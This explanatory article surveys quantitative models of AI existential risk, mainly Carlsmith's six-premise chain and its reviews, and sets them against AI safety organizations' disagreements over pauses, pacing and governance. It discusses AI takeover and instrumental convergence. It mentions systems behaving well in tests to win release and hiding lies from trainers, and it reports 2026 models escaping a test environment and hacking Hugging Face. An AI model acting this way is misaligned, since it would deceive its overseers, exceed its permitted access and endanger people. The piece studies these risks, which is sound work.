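# Quantitative models of AI existential risk and the strategic disagreements of AI safety organizations

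## What are these models, and what do the organizations disagree about?

Quantitative models of AI existential risk estimate how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers split the risk into parts, assign a number to each and combine the numbers. Most models deal with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and AI takeover, an irreversible loss of human control to AI systems. Some also estimate how much a policy or a given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

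AI safety organizations often disagree about how a foundation should spend, say, ten million dollars, even when they fear the same catastrophe. The foundation could fund technical research on making AI systems safe. It could campaign for a pause, which would temporarily stop the most advanced ("frontier") models from becoming more capable. Or it could fund governance, meaning the laws, inspectors and monitoring equipment that any future restriction would need.

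### What the main groups recommend

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the control of advanced AI since the 2000s, wants a long-term international halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research compares a halt with a US national project, light regulation and mutual threats of sabotage, and rejects the other three because MIRI expects extinction by default if companies build superhuman systems with present methods. If governments won't halt development yet, MIRI wants them to first build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt it later. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking AI chips.

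PauseAI, a grassroots campaign group, asks governments for a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus on its safety. More than 50,000 people had signed the call for this ban when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it.

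The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends that the United States and China slow down together. Its *AI 2040* introduces "Plan A", a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group would also accept one country starting alone. Its *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules that Washington could impose by itself, based on an estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped.

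Other researchers doubt that governments will do much, and work on what an AI company might adopt by itself. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks five plans by the political will they need and concludes that effort should go mainly to those that need less. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. In Plan C, a leading company uses a two- to nine-month lead over its competitors for safety work. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.

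Leaders of the frontier companies now favour pacing, which slows or schedules capability gains without stopping them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), are the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. But he wants laws that set speed limits, to prevent AI systems from taking over all the work of designing their successors.

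The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts preparation first. It proposes 23 measures, including more money for the government's AI testing centre and a programme to develop verification technology. It chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appeared. Restrictions would follow only if automated AI research crossed a threshold that experts had set in advance.

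Semafor reports that accelerationists, who favour the fastest possible development of AI, dismiss the "doomer" notion that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. That notion is easier to reject than the models' estimates, since a 10 percent risk is far from inevitable but still enormous. To rebut the case for action, sceptics must argue that the risk is too small, or too hard to change, to justify acting.

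### Credence, hazard and marginal value

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone whose credence in an AI takeover this century is 20 percent thinks it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 20 red balls and 80 white ones. There is no long record of AI takeovers from which to compute a frequency, so every headline figure in this field is a credence, even when it is the result of a long calculation.

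A *conditional probability* is the chance that one thing is true, assuming another is. If companies have an 80 percent chance of building superhuman AI by 2040, and a takeover has a 25 percent chance *given* that they do, the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, or 20 percent.

*Decomposition* splits one hard probability into several that people estimate separately and then combine. The same 20 percent might come from 0.8 (companies build superhuman AI) × 0.5 (it is misaligned, given that they build it) × 0.5 (it takes over, given that it is misaligned). Each factor has to be conditional on all the earlier steps. Otherwise the product is wrong whenever the steps share causes, as when a reckless race makes both misalignment and loss of control more likely.

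A *hazard rate* is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a steady 1 percent a month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11.4 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's 1 percent applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

Hazards add up over time, and probabilities do not. Let H be the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard over the whole dangerous period. Cut the period into n short slices with a hazard of H/n each. The chance of surviving every slice is (1 − H/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−H) as the slices get thinner. The probability of catastrophe is therefore

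P = 1 − e^(−H), and in the other direction H = −ln(1 − P).

The AI Futures Project gives 75 percent as an illustrative figure for the risk from AI development at full speed. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of H = −ln(0.25) = 1.386, or about 0.077 a month if spread evenly over 18 months.

The conversion matters because safety measures act on the hazard, while people argue about the probability. Halving the hazard throughout lowers H from 1.386 to 0.693, and the probability from 75 percent to 50. This 25-point reduction is the largest that halving the hazard can produce. The same halving lowers a 99 percent risk only to 90 percent, and a 2 percent risk by about one percentage point, so more pessimism does not always make a given piece of safety work more valuable.

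*Marginal value* is what the next unit of effort adds to the work already under way. Suppose the first ten million dollars of research cuts the risk from 20 percent to 19, and the second ten million cuts it from 19 to 18.8. The marginal value of the second grant is 0.2 percentage points, or 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), although the two grants average 60. A foundation with ten million dollars left needs the marginal figure, which it can't get from the probability of catastrophe alone. Two people can agree that the risk is 50 percent and still fund different work, because one thinks technical research is hopeless and gives to a treaty campaign, while the other thinks a treaty is hopeless and gives to technical research.

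### Four kinds of model

*Chains of premises* are the oldest and simplest kind. The modeller lists steps that must all occur before the catastrophe, gives each a conditional probability and multiplies them. One much-discussed chain starts with whether it becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that make plans and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, and it ends with the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If one person arrives at 5 percent and another at 40, they can compare their probabilities for each step to find where they disagree. The result covers only the route that the chain describes, so the risk from other routes has to be added. A plain chain also doesn't include time or budgets, so it can't show what another year of research would change.

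*Hazard models* calculate how risk accumulates over time. The modeller assumes a hazard rate for each stage of AI development and how fast safety research lowers it (the safety productivity). These models are used to examine whether slower development reduces the total risk or only spreads it out. For example, a dangerous period of 12 months at a hazard of 2 percent a month gives a total risk of 21.5 percent. If the period lasts 24 months at the same hazard, the total rises to 38.4 percent. If the slower pace lowers the hazard to 0.5 percent a month, the total over 24 months is only 11.3 percent. The result therefore depends on the assumed link between time and safety, which nobody has measured for systems that do not yet exist. Hazard models also cannot show whether any government would impose the delay.

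*Tables of risk under different policies* give one probability for each course of action without modeling the mechanism. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk run from 7 percent under Plan A, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, to 75 percent under Plan E, with almost no dedicated effort, a difference of 68 percentage points. The value of working toward a better plan depends as much on the chance of bringing it about as on this difference, and the table doesn't estimate that chance. If a year of campaigning raised the chance of Plan A by one in a thousand, and the alternative were Plan E, the year would reduce takeover risk by about 0.07 percentage points.

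*Cost-effectiveness and welfare models* are the most directly relevant to the foundation's decision. A cost-effectiveness model divides the reduction in risk by the money spent to achieve it. A welfare model also counts what people lose by waiting. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a personal example of that loss, the death of Amodei's father from a disease that became curable a few years later. If a year's delay caused six million deaths by postponing cures but lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the world's eight billion people in expectation, far more than would die because of it. If it lowered the risk by only one twentieth of a point, it would save four million, fewer than would die. These models take their risk figures from one of the other three kinds, including any errors. They also have to assign a value to people not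 yet born, which no evidence about AI can settle.

### The argument in 2026

Until recently, this debate was mostly among researchers and their funders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. IFP later counted over 1,300 signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI systems.

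They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories also disagree with one another. The letter is therefore weak evidence of a shared estimate of the risk. IFP finds three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that the option to pace is a good response. IFP judges that only the first has much empirical support so far, and that the other two rest more on qualitative argument. IFP also traces some of the disagreement over pacing to different forecasts of how far automation can go and how much it would speed things up. An explicit model can at least show where such forecasts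 differ.

Amodei's September essay went further than the letter and called for slower capability gains. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race for market share is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but objects to the essay on grounds unrelated to probabilities. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it.

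On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a starting point for shared standards. The company favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

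Anthropic's chief science officer replied within the week in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of a shared measure and published Anthropic's own figures, but considered perplexity a flawed basis for a limit. Perplexity describes a model after its initial training on text, so it misses what the model gains later from reinforcement learning, when it learns to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit while making its systems more capable.

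Limits on capability are an indirect way to limit risk. The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap risk directly, for example at less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. The group admits that such assessments are subjective and that companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe. This rule would cap a hazard rate, and the assessors would need a model to estimate it.

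## How does a chain of premises become a probability of catastrophe?

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the best-known chain of premises about AI while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), he splits the risk into six claims, gives each a credence assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the credences together. His 2021 estimate was about 5 percent by 2070.

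The chain covers only what Carlsmith calls misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI system gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend because something is wrong with its objectives. He focuses on this because other failures are easier to contain. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A capable system with faulty objectives might resist correction, since money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any objective. Researchers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. Carlsmith regards it as an empirical hypothesis and as one of the places where the argument's abstractions are most likely to mislead.

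### The six premises

The *timelines* premise, to which Carlsmith assigns 65 percent, is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world, and that model can represent what gaining power over people would achieve. AlphaGo plans its moves in the board game Go, but it models only the board, so it isn't strategically aware. The 65 percent is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on Open Philanthropy's research and on expert opinion. One Open Philanthropy study put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65 percent. Experts' answers in a 2017 survey varied with the wording of the question. Their median probability was more than 30 or more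 than 50 percent that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066, but only 3 or 10 percent that labour would be fully automated by then.

Carlsmith assigns 80 percent to the premise that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. He uses "incentive" broadly enough that there is an incentive to make flammable tables if they are the cheapest to make, even if buyers would rather have safe ones. His main reason for expecting these incentives is that planning with a broad view of the world is useful for running a company or a research programme. The other 20 percent is mostly for the possibility that collections of narrow tools do the work instead. He notes that people have often been wrong when they argued that a machine would need some ability because humans use it for the same task.

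The *alignment difficulty* premise, which is given a 40 percent probability, is that building APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. One difficulty is that developers train systems on imperfect measures of what they want. An AI system that earned points for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to circle and keep hitting the same blocks. Training on a perfect measure can still produce the wrong objective. If every maze in training has a green arrow at its exit, a system may learn to look for arrows instead of the exit. A strategically aware system might also behave well in tests so that its developers will release it.

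Carlsmith still goes no higher than 40 percent, because the premise covers only the situations a system will actually encounter. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any physically possible situation, but avoiding the behaviour in practice may be much easier, especially if developers train hard against every instance they can see.

If the earlier premises hold, Carlsmith gives a 65 percent probability to *high-impact failures*, in which deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. In that case, the world contains misaligned systems that are tempting to use, and many companies and governments with different levels of caution. Much of the remaining 35 percent comes from the possibility of *warning shots*, visible failures in weaker systems that prompt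 people to respond. Carlsmith thinks relying on them would be overoptimistic. Punishing a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that its trainers detect, and more capable systems will make fewer of the mistakes that expose them.

Carlsmith assigns 40 percent to the *disempowerment* premise, that the power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, an AI takeover. He sees a very large gap between a trillion dollars of damage and this outcome. People have also held back from technologies before. Several countries cut their use of nuclear power after accidents, and scientists do not clone humans. Correction could still fail if capabilities rise very quickly, or if safe systems cost so much more than risky ones that careful developers fall behind.

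Carlsmith assigns 95 percent to the *Catastrophe* premise, that losing power in this way would destroy most of humanity's long-term potential. He says he had not thought about this premise very much. Someone who expects the AI systems to create a good future themselves could reject it.

Multiplying Carlsmith's six credences gives a probability of catastrophe of 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent. The first four multiply to 13.5 percent, so he gave about one chance in seven to a trillion-dollar failure of this kind by 2070.

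### From 5 percent to more than 10

Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on his estimate. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which some premise is false, such as a system escaping from a laboratory that never meant to release it.

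The number of steps is also a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents the same basic argument in four steps. Some critics think long chains push estimates down, so Carlsmith checked his result with a three-step version that assigned 65 percent to timelines, 35 percent to alignment difficulty and 20 percent to a catastrophe after that. The product is 4.6 percent, close to his original estimate, although he admits he was used to the six-step numbers by then.

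In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The note he added to the report gives only the new total, without reasons or revised credences. If his credences in the timelines and incentives premises had both risen to 100 percent and nothing else had changed, the product would be 9.9 percent. Greater confidence that APS systems are coming therefore can't explain the whole change. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise, or added some probability for routes to catastrophe outside the chain.

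A doubling within 13 months is a large change. In a later essay, Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their own credence will later double. A consistent person's credence today equals the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, someone who sees a 60 percent chance of ending up at 10 percent should already be at 6 percent or higher, rather than 5.

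### What the product implies for priorities

Halving any one of the six credences in Carlsmith's report halves the estimated probability of catastrophe, from 5.1 percent to 2.6, so the formula alone gives no reason to work on alignment difficulty instead of disempowerment. The report does not compare ways of reducing the risk. To do that, a funder has to judge which credence a given effort can move, by how much and at what cost.

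Suppose the foundation with ten million dollars is choosing between a technical research grant and a treaty campaign. The research grant would lower the probability that alignment is difficult from 40 percent to 39.6 percent. This is a relative cut of 1 percent, so it lowers the total risk of 5.1 percent by the same proportion, or about 5 basis points. The campaign has one chance in fifty of halving the probability of high-impact failures, so its expected relative cut is also 1 percent. The two grants are then equally valuable, but a funder who gives the campaign one chance in twenty-five will prefer it. The decision depends entirely on guesses about what each grant would achieve, and the chain doesn't include them.

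Relative reductions in risk are the right ones to compare, because a percentage point is a larger share of a low probability than of a high one. Lowering the probability of disempowerment from 40 to 30 percent removes a quarter of the risk, while lowering the probability of catastrophe from 95 to 85 percent removes about a tenth.

Technical research acts most directly on alignment difficulty, by making safe systems easier to build. Better testing also reduces high-impact failures, since a developer who finds a fault before release can hold the system back. Containing untrusted systems, which Redwood Research studies, reduces the chance that a failure grows into a takeover. Technical work can also backfire. Carlsmith observes that companies have little reason to deploy a system that obviously misbehaves. A fix that removes the visible misbehaviour but leaves the faulty objective makes companies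 more likely to deploy a dangerous system.

A pause first affects the timelines premise, where the 2070 deadline distorts the result. A halt until 2071 would bring the product close to zero, even if development resumed the next day with no better safety methods. A ten-year pause with productive research might leave the timelines premise almost unchanged, because APS systems would still arrive well before 2070. That pause would have to reduce the estimated risk by lowering credences in the later premises, so a supporter has to estimate separately how much each year of delay improves safety.

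Governance can affect several premises at once. Legal liability weakens the incentive to build risky systems. Licensing and inspection make it less likely that the least careful developer deploys one. The "off switch" that MIRI wants would let governments stop a failure before it became a takeover. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied, modest reductions compound. A policy that cut the probabilities of the premises about incentives, high-impact failures and disempowerment by a tenth each would cut the total risk by 27 percent. Carlsmith bases much of his credence in high-impact failures on his pessimism about international coordination. A reader who shares that pessimism has reason to think a treaty would be valuable but also to doubt that one can be negotiated.

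### How others filled in the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to read the draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published twelve of their reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Later, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their answers.

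| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers' median (range) | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% (10% to over 99%) | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% (20% to 90%) | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57.5% (0.1% to 80%) | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% (10% to 95%) | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% (under 1% to 95%) | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% (under 0.1% to 98%) | 40% |
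| Overall | 5% | about 3% (0.00002% to over 77%) | 1% |

The reviewers' medians are calculated from their published answers. Nate Soares of MIRI merged several premises, so his answers count only toward the timelines and overall rows. The reviewer who gave the lowest figure for catastrophe may have misread the question.

The reviewers' answers were not fully independent of Carlsmith's. Leopold Aschenbrenner's completed form, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), includes instructions for reviewers to read the report first, and the report contains Carlsmith's numbers. Aschenbrenner gave the same credence as Carlsmith on three of the six premises, and four reviewers matched Carlsmith's 80 percent for incentives.

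Even so, the totals differ by a factor of several million. The lowest comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave alignment difficulty 0.1 percent and disempowerment 0.5 percent. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted any disempowerment would be permanent. At the other end, Soares calls 5 percent "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He expects governments and companies to respond so badly that they could fail even if alignment is not very hard. He also thinks few AI systems would be capable enough to cause a huge failure yet weak enough for people to correct it afterwards.

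Comparing the credences of two less extreme reviewers, premise by premise, shows where they disagree. Those of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project multiply to 44 percent. Those of Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, multiply to 0.4 percent, about 108 times less. They differ most on alignment difficulty, to which Kokotajlo gave 75 percent and Garfinkel 15, a factor of five. They differ by a factor of 3.2 on disempowerment, 2.6 on timelines, and 2.6 on the other three premises combined. Garfinkel thought it plausible that developers could easily select for systems that do not seek power, which experiments might test. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65 percent, well above his own product, so he either saw risks outside the chain or doubted that multiplying the credences gives the right total.

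The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technical problem, but they expected people to contain the damage. They thought that APS systems were more likely than he did, that the incentives to build them were stronger, and that alignment was harder. Their medians for these three premises multiply to 42 percent, compared with his 21 percent. For the rest of the chain, from a hard alignment problem to an existential catastrophe, their medians multiply to 0.5 percent and his credences to 25 percent. The largest part of this difference, a factor of eight, comes from the premise about disempowerment.

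Working alone in September 2022, the superforecasters gave median probabilities of 13.5 percent for disempowerment and 76.5 percent for catastrophe. Both medians fell sharply after the forecasters could question one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters also added forecasts. Their median for the overall probability nevertheless rose from 0.3 to 1 percent. The final figure is about five times the product of their medians for the six premises, so the answers are not exactly consistent. The forecasters also gave APS systems by 2070 a probability of 80 percent, but artificial general intelligence by 2070 only 40 percent. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ, but questions whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

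Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate but did not move far toward the superforecasters' estimate. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and their record is less proven on questions that take decades to resolve. He also regards the catastrophe premise as largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill gives no special authority. These are fair reasons for caution, but he admitted in 2021 that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. The superforecasters are a useful check on that group's views, and their low estimate for disempowerment is the one that most needs a response.

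### The chain as software

The reviewers' credences differ so much that it is unclear how a decision-maker should use them. Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) turned Carlsmith's chain into an interactive model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. They built it in Analytica, a program that displays a calculation as a diagram of linked variables. The model was part of Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), a project that maps the arguments about AI risk and aims to compare conflicting models of it. They hoped to repeat the success of an earlier model about old oil platforms off the Californian coast, which helped 20 of 22 feuding organisations agree on a plan.

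A user of the model sets six credences with sliders and sees their product next to the products of Carlsmith's and the reviewers' credences. The user can then replace each credence with a probability distribution that is wider where the reviewers disagreed more. The software repeatedly draws a random value from each of the six distributions and multiplies the six values. In one published result, half of the simulated experts put the risk below 1 percent, and one in ten put it above 15 percent.

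Greater uncertainty about the premises can lower the median of their product while leaving its mean unchanged. Suppose the probability of each of two premises is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Their median is 9 percent, but their mean is 25 percent, the same as if both premises had a probability of 50 percent. When Martin and colleagues added more and more uncertainty to Carlsmith's credences, the median fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent while the mean barely changed. A re-analysis by the pseudonymous writer Froolow had already drawn attention to this fall, but Martin and colleagues argue that it does not mean the risk is lower, because the mean is the right guide for decisions.

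The same issue affects any attempt to sum up the twelve reviewers in one number, so a funder could quote about 3, 9 or 17 percent. The median of the reviewers' own overall estimates is about 3 percent, but high estimates from Soares, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland raise the mean to about 17 percent. The model's median for the reviewers is 9.15 percent, close to the product of their medians in the table, 8.9 percent.

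The difference arises partly because reviewers who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about others. In the example with two premises, if both premises always have the same value, the only possible products are 1 and 81 percent, and the mean rises from 25 to 41 percent. Martin and colleagues treat the premises as independent but acknowledge that they probably aren't.

They also added a separate branch for evidence that does not depend on Carlsmith's steps. It covers five broad considerations, including the fact that humans displaced other species by being more intelligent, which counts toward the risk, and the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe, which counts against it. The user gives this branch a credence and chooses its weight relative to the chain. The weights are not based on data, but they are at least explicit, and someone who distrusts long arguments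 can give the chain less weight.

Research fellows who discussed the model at a workshop found problems with its premises. One premise makes a trillion dollars of damage an intermediate step, which is odd for a takeover that proceeds quietly, or by legal means such as people handing over more and more decisions. Even if alignment is hard, some developers may succeed at it and use their systems for defence, so any estimate of the chance of high-impact failures has to average over very different worlds, with and without such defenders. Several fellows wanted to split the alignment premise into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one.

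Martin and colleagues wanted models of this kind to help estimate the value of policies, but the inputs they describe are credences and weights, and none represents a budget or a law. To estimate the value of a pause in AI development, a user still has to guess which inputs it would change and by how much.

### What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 change

The evidence since 2021 bears most strongly on timelines and incentives. AI companies now sell general-purpose agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and IFP finds much empirical support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. One can still dispute whether any current system meets Carlsmith's whole definition, but with more than four decades left before 2070, his 65 percent estimate now looks too low. The market for general-purpose agents also counts against his main doubt about incentives, which was that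 narrow tools might make agents unnecessary.

The evidence on alignment difficulty is more mixed. Carlsmith's 2021 list of what a power-seeking system might do includes breaking out of a contained environment and hacking, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did both. The incident resembles the warning shots he describes and shows that developers do not yet reliably prevent such behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether they could prevent it with more effort. Faster progress also removes one of his reasons for hope, that researchers might have fifty years to solve the problem.

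People's responses to such incidents are better evidence about high-impact failures than the incidents are, because Carlsmith's 35 percent chance of avoiding these failures depends partly on people acting on warnings. The employees' letter and the companies' proposals for pacing show that people noticed, but not yet that the least careful developer will change course. No AI failure has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage, so there is still no direct evidence on how often a failure of that size would grow into a takeover.

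Carlsmith and the superforecasters would still disagree if they were all certain of the first two premises, on timelines and incentives. With both premises set to 100 percent and the others unchanged, Carlsmith's product rises from 5.1 to 9.9 percent, and the product of the superforecasters' medians rises from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The ratio between the two products grows from about 25 to about 34, because the superforecasters were already closer to certainty on both premises. More evidence that powerful AI agents are coming will therefore not resolve the dispute, which is mainly about whether people could still stop a misaligned system once it had begun to do serious harm.

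## Why do models of the same risk give such different answers?

A model's structure can affect its result as much as its inputs do. Modellers choose whether to list the steps to catastrophe or to survival, how to combine different people's answers, and whether to start from a mechanism or from past events. Each choice can make the estimate several times higher or lower.

### Steps to catastrophe or steps to survival

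Suppose a modeller lists six steps and gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. That is the risk if the steps lead to catastrophe, but if they are the steps needed for survival (developers notice that a system is misaligned, they find a remedy, every competitor adopts it, and so on), the risk is about 74 percent.

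Neither the list of steps to catastrophe nor the list of steps to survival is logically better than the other. If catastrophe needs all six steps, the failure of any one is enough for survival, so a consistent person gets the same risk from either list. Someone who accepts both lists is inconsistent, because a 26 percent chance of catastrophe and a 26 percent chance of survival leave 48 percent unaccounted for, but a person who fills in only one list never notices the conflict. To match a 26 percent risk, each of the six survival steps would have to be about 95 percent likely.

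Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, since catastrophe needs every premise to be true. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts it with the disjunctive view of Nate Soares, who thinks that any of several conditions would be enough for catastrophe and that survival needs many things to go right. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that one reason is that people have a harder task than a hostile or indifferent AI system would. To end the danger, people would have to use an AI system to stop every other system from destroying the world, and then pass control to some process that makes the future go well. A system that doesn't care about humanity can choose among many cruder and more destructive actions.

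Soares also assigned his own probabilities to the steps in Carlsmith's three-step chain. He chose 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 percent. A list of steps to catastrophe can therefore produce a very high estimate. The two totals differ by a factor of about 17 entirely because the inputs differ, by factors of 1.3 for timelines, 2.7 for alignment difficulty and almost 5 for the final step to catastrophe. Soares still thought 77 percent was a bit low, because he suspected that he had not fully corrected for the effect of the format and he saw some risk from scenarios in which one of the premises is false.

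Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, explained how the format might lower people's estimates. Board-game players often plan around "win conditions", positions from which they would be fairly sure of winning. For AI, Lifland's win condition is a stable state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. A reader who works through steps to catastrophe tends to picture one system and ask whether it would take over, but safety depends on every developer. If each of ten developers independently had a 5 percent chance of releasing a system that takes over, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Some premises may therefore deserve very high probabilities, which people hesitate to write down because such numbers feel overconfident. Lifland's own six credences multiply to 30 percent.

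Carlsmith agreed that such a stable state matters, but thought that reasoning back from a good future made the question too broad. People misusing obedient AI systems, or a disaster unrelated to AI, could also prevent a good future. This is a fair objection to a chain that ends in an ideal world, but it doesn't address Lifland's narrower point about the number of developers, because a modeller can include that number without describing an ideal world.

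### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, which made his chance of winning about 2 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used the forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many stages, assigns a probability to each, and multiplies them to get a misleadingly small number. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's reasoning implied a 25 percent chance that Trump would pass the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

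When multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages gives too low an answer, Yudkowsky blames three errors. The most important, in his account, is that people fail to condition each probability on the earlier stages having happened. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people had thought, and so more likely to survive the fifth. Another error is to treat a stage as necessary when there are ways around it. Finally, people avoid extreme numbers. If the right credence for each of six steps is 95 percent, the product is 74 percent, but someone who never goes above 80 percent will get at most 26 percent.

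One surprising election, picked after the event, can't show that chains usually mislead. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* also accepts that a low forecast for Trump may have been reasonable at the start, and criticises only what Silver's numbers implied about the later stages.

Carlsmith avoids the first error on paper by making each premise conditional on the earlier ones. It is harder to know whether people who estimate the probabilities really imagine a world where four alarming things have already happened. On the second error, Carlsmith doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up more than about half of the total risk, so including them would at most double his estimate. His three-step version gave almost the same total, which is a partial check on the third error.

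He also replied that refusing to decompose a claim can hide real conjunctions. Someone who judges "AI takeover" as a single claim may picture one vivid story and forget that it requires powerful systems, a failure to align them and a failure to contain them. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how a long list of alternative routes can also mislead, by inflating the total. Five independent routes with a 20 percent chance each give a 67 percent risk. If all five depend on the same underlying condition and would occur together, the risk is 20 percent.

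### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with an argument that has two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. In a commentary on the paper, Vredenburgh says that most writers assume humanity will continue and ask what might end it, whereas Cappelen and colleagues assume its destruction and ask what might prevent it.

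Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can fail in two ways. Scientific obstacles could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful systems do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that would. Doom requires all four of these "survival stories" to fail, so its probability is

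P(doom) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄),

where each s is the chance that a story comes true, given that the earlier ones have not.

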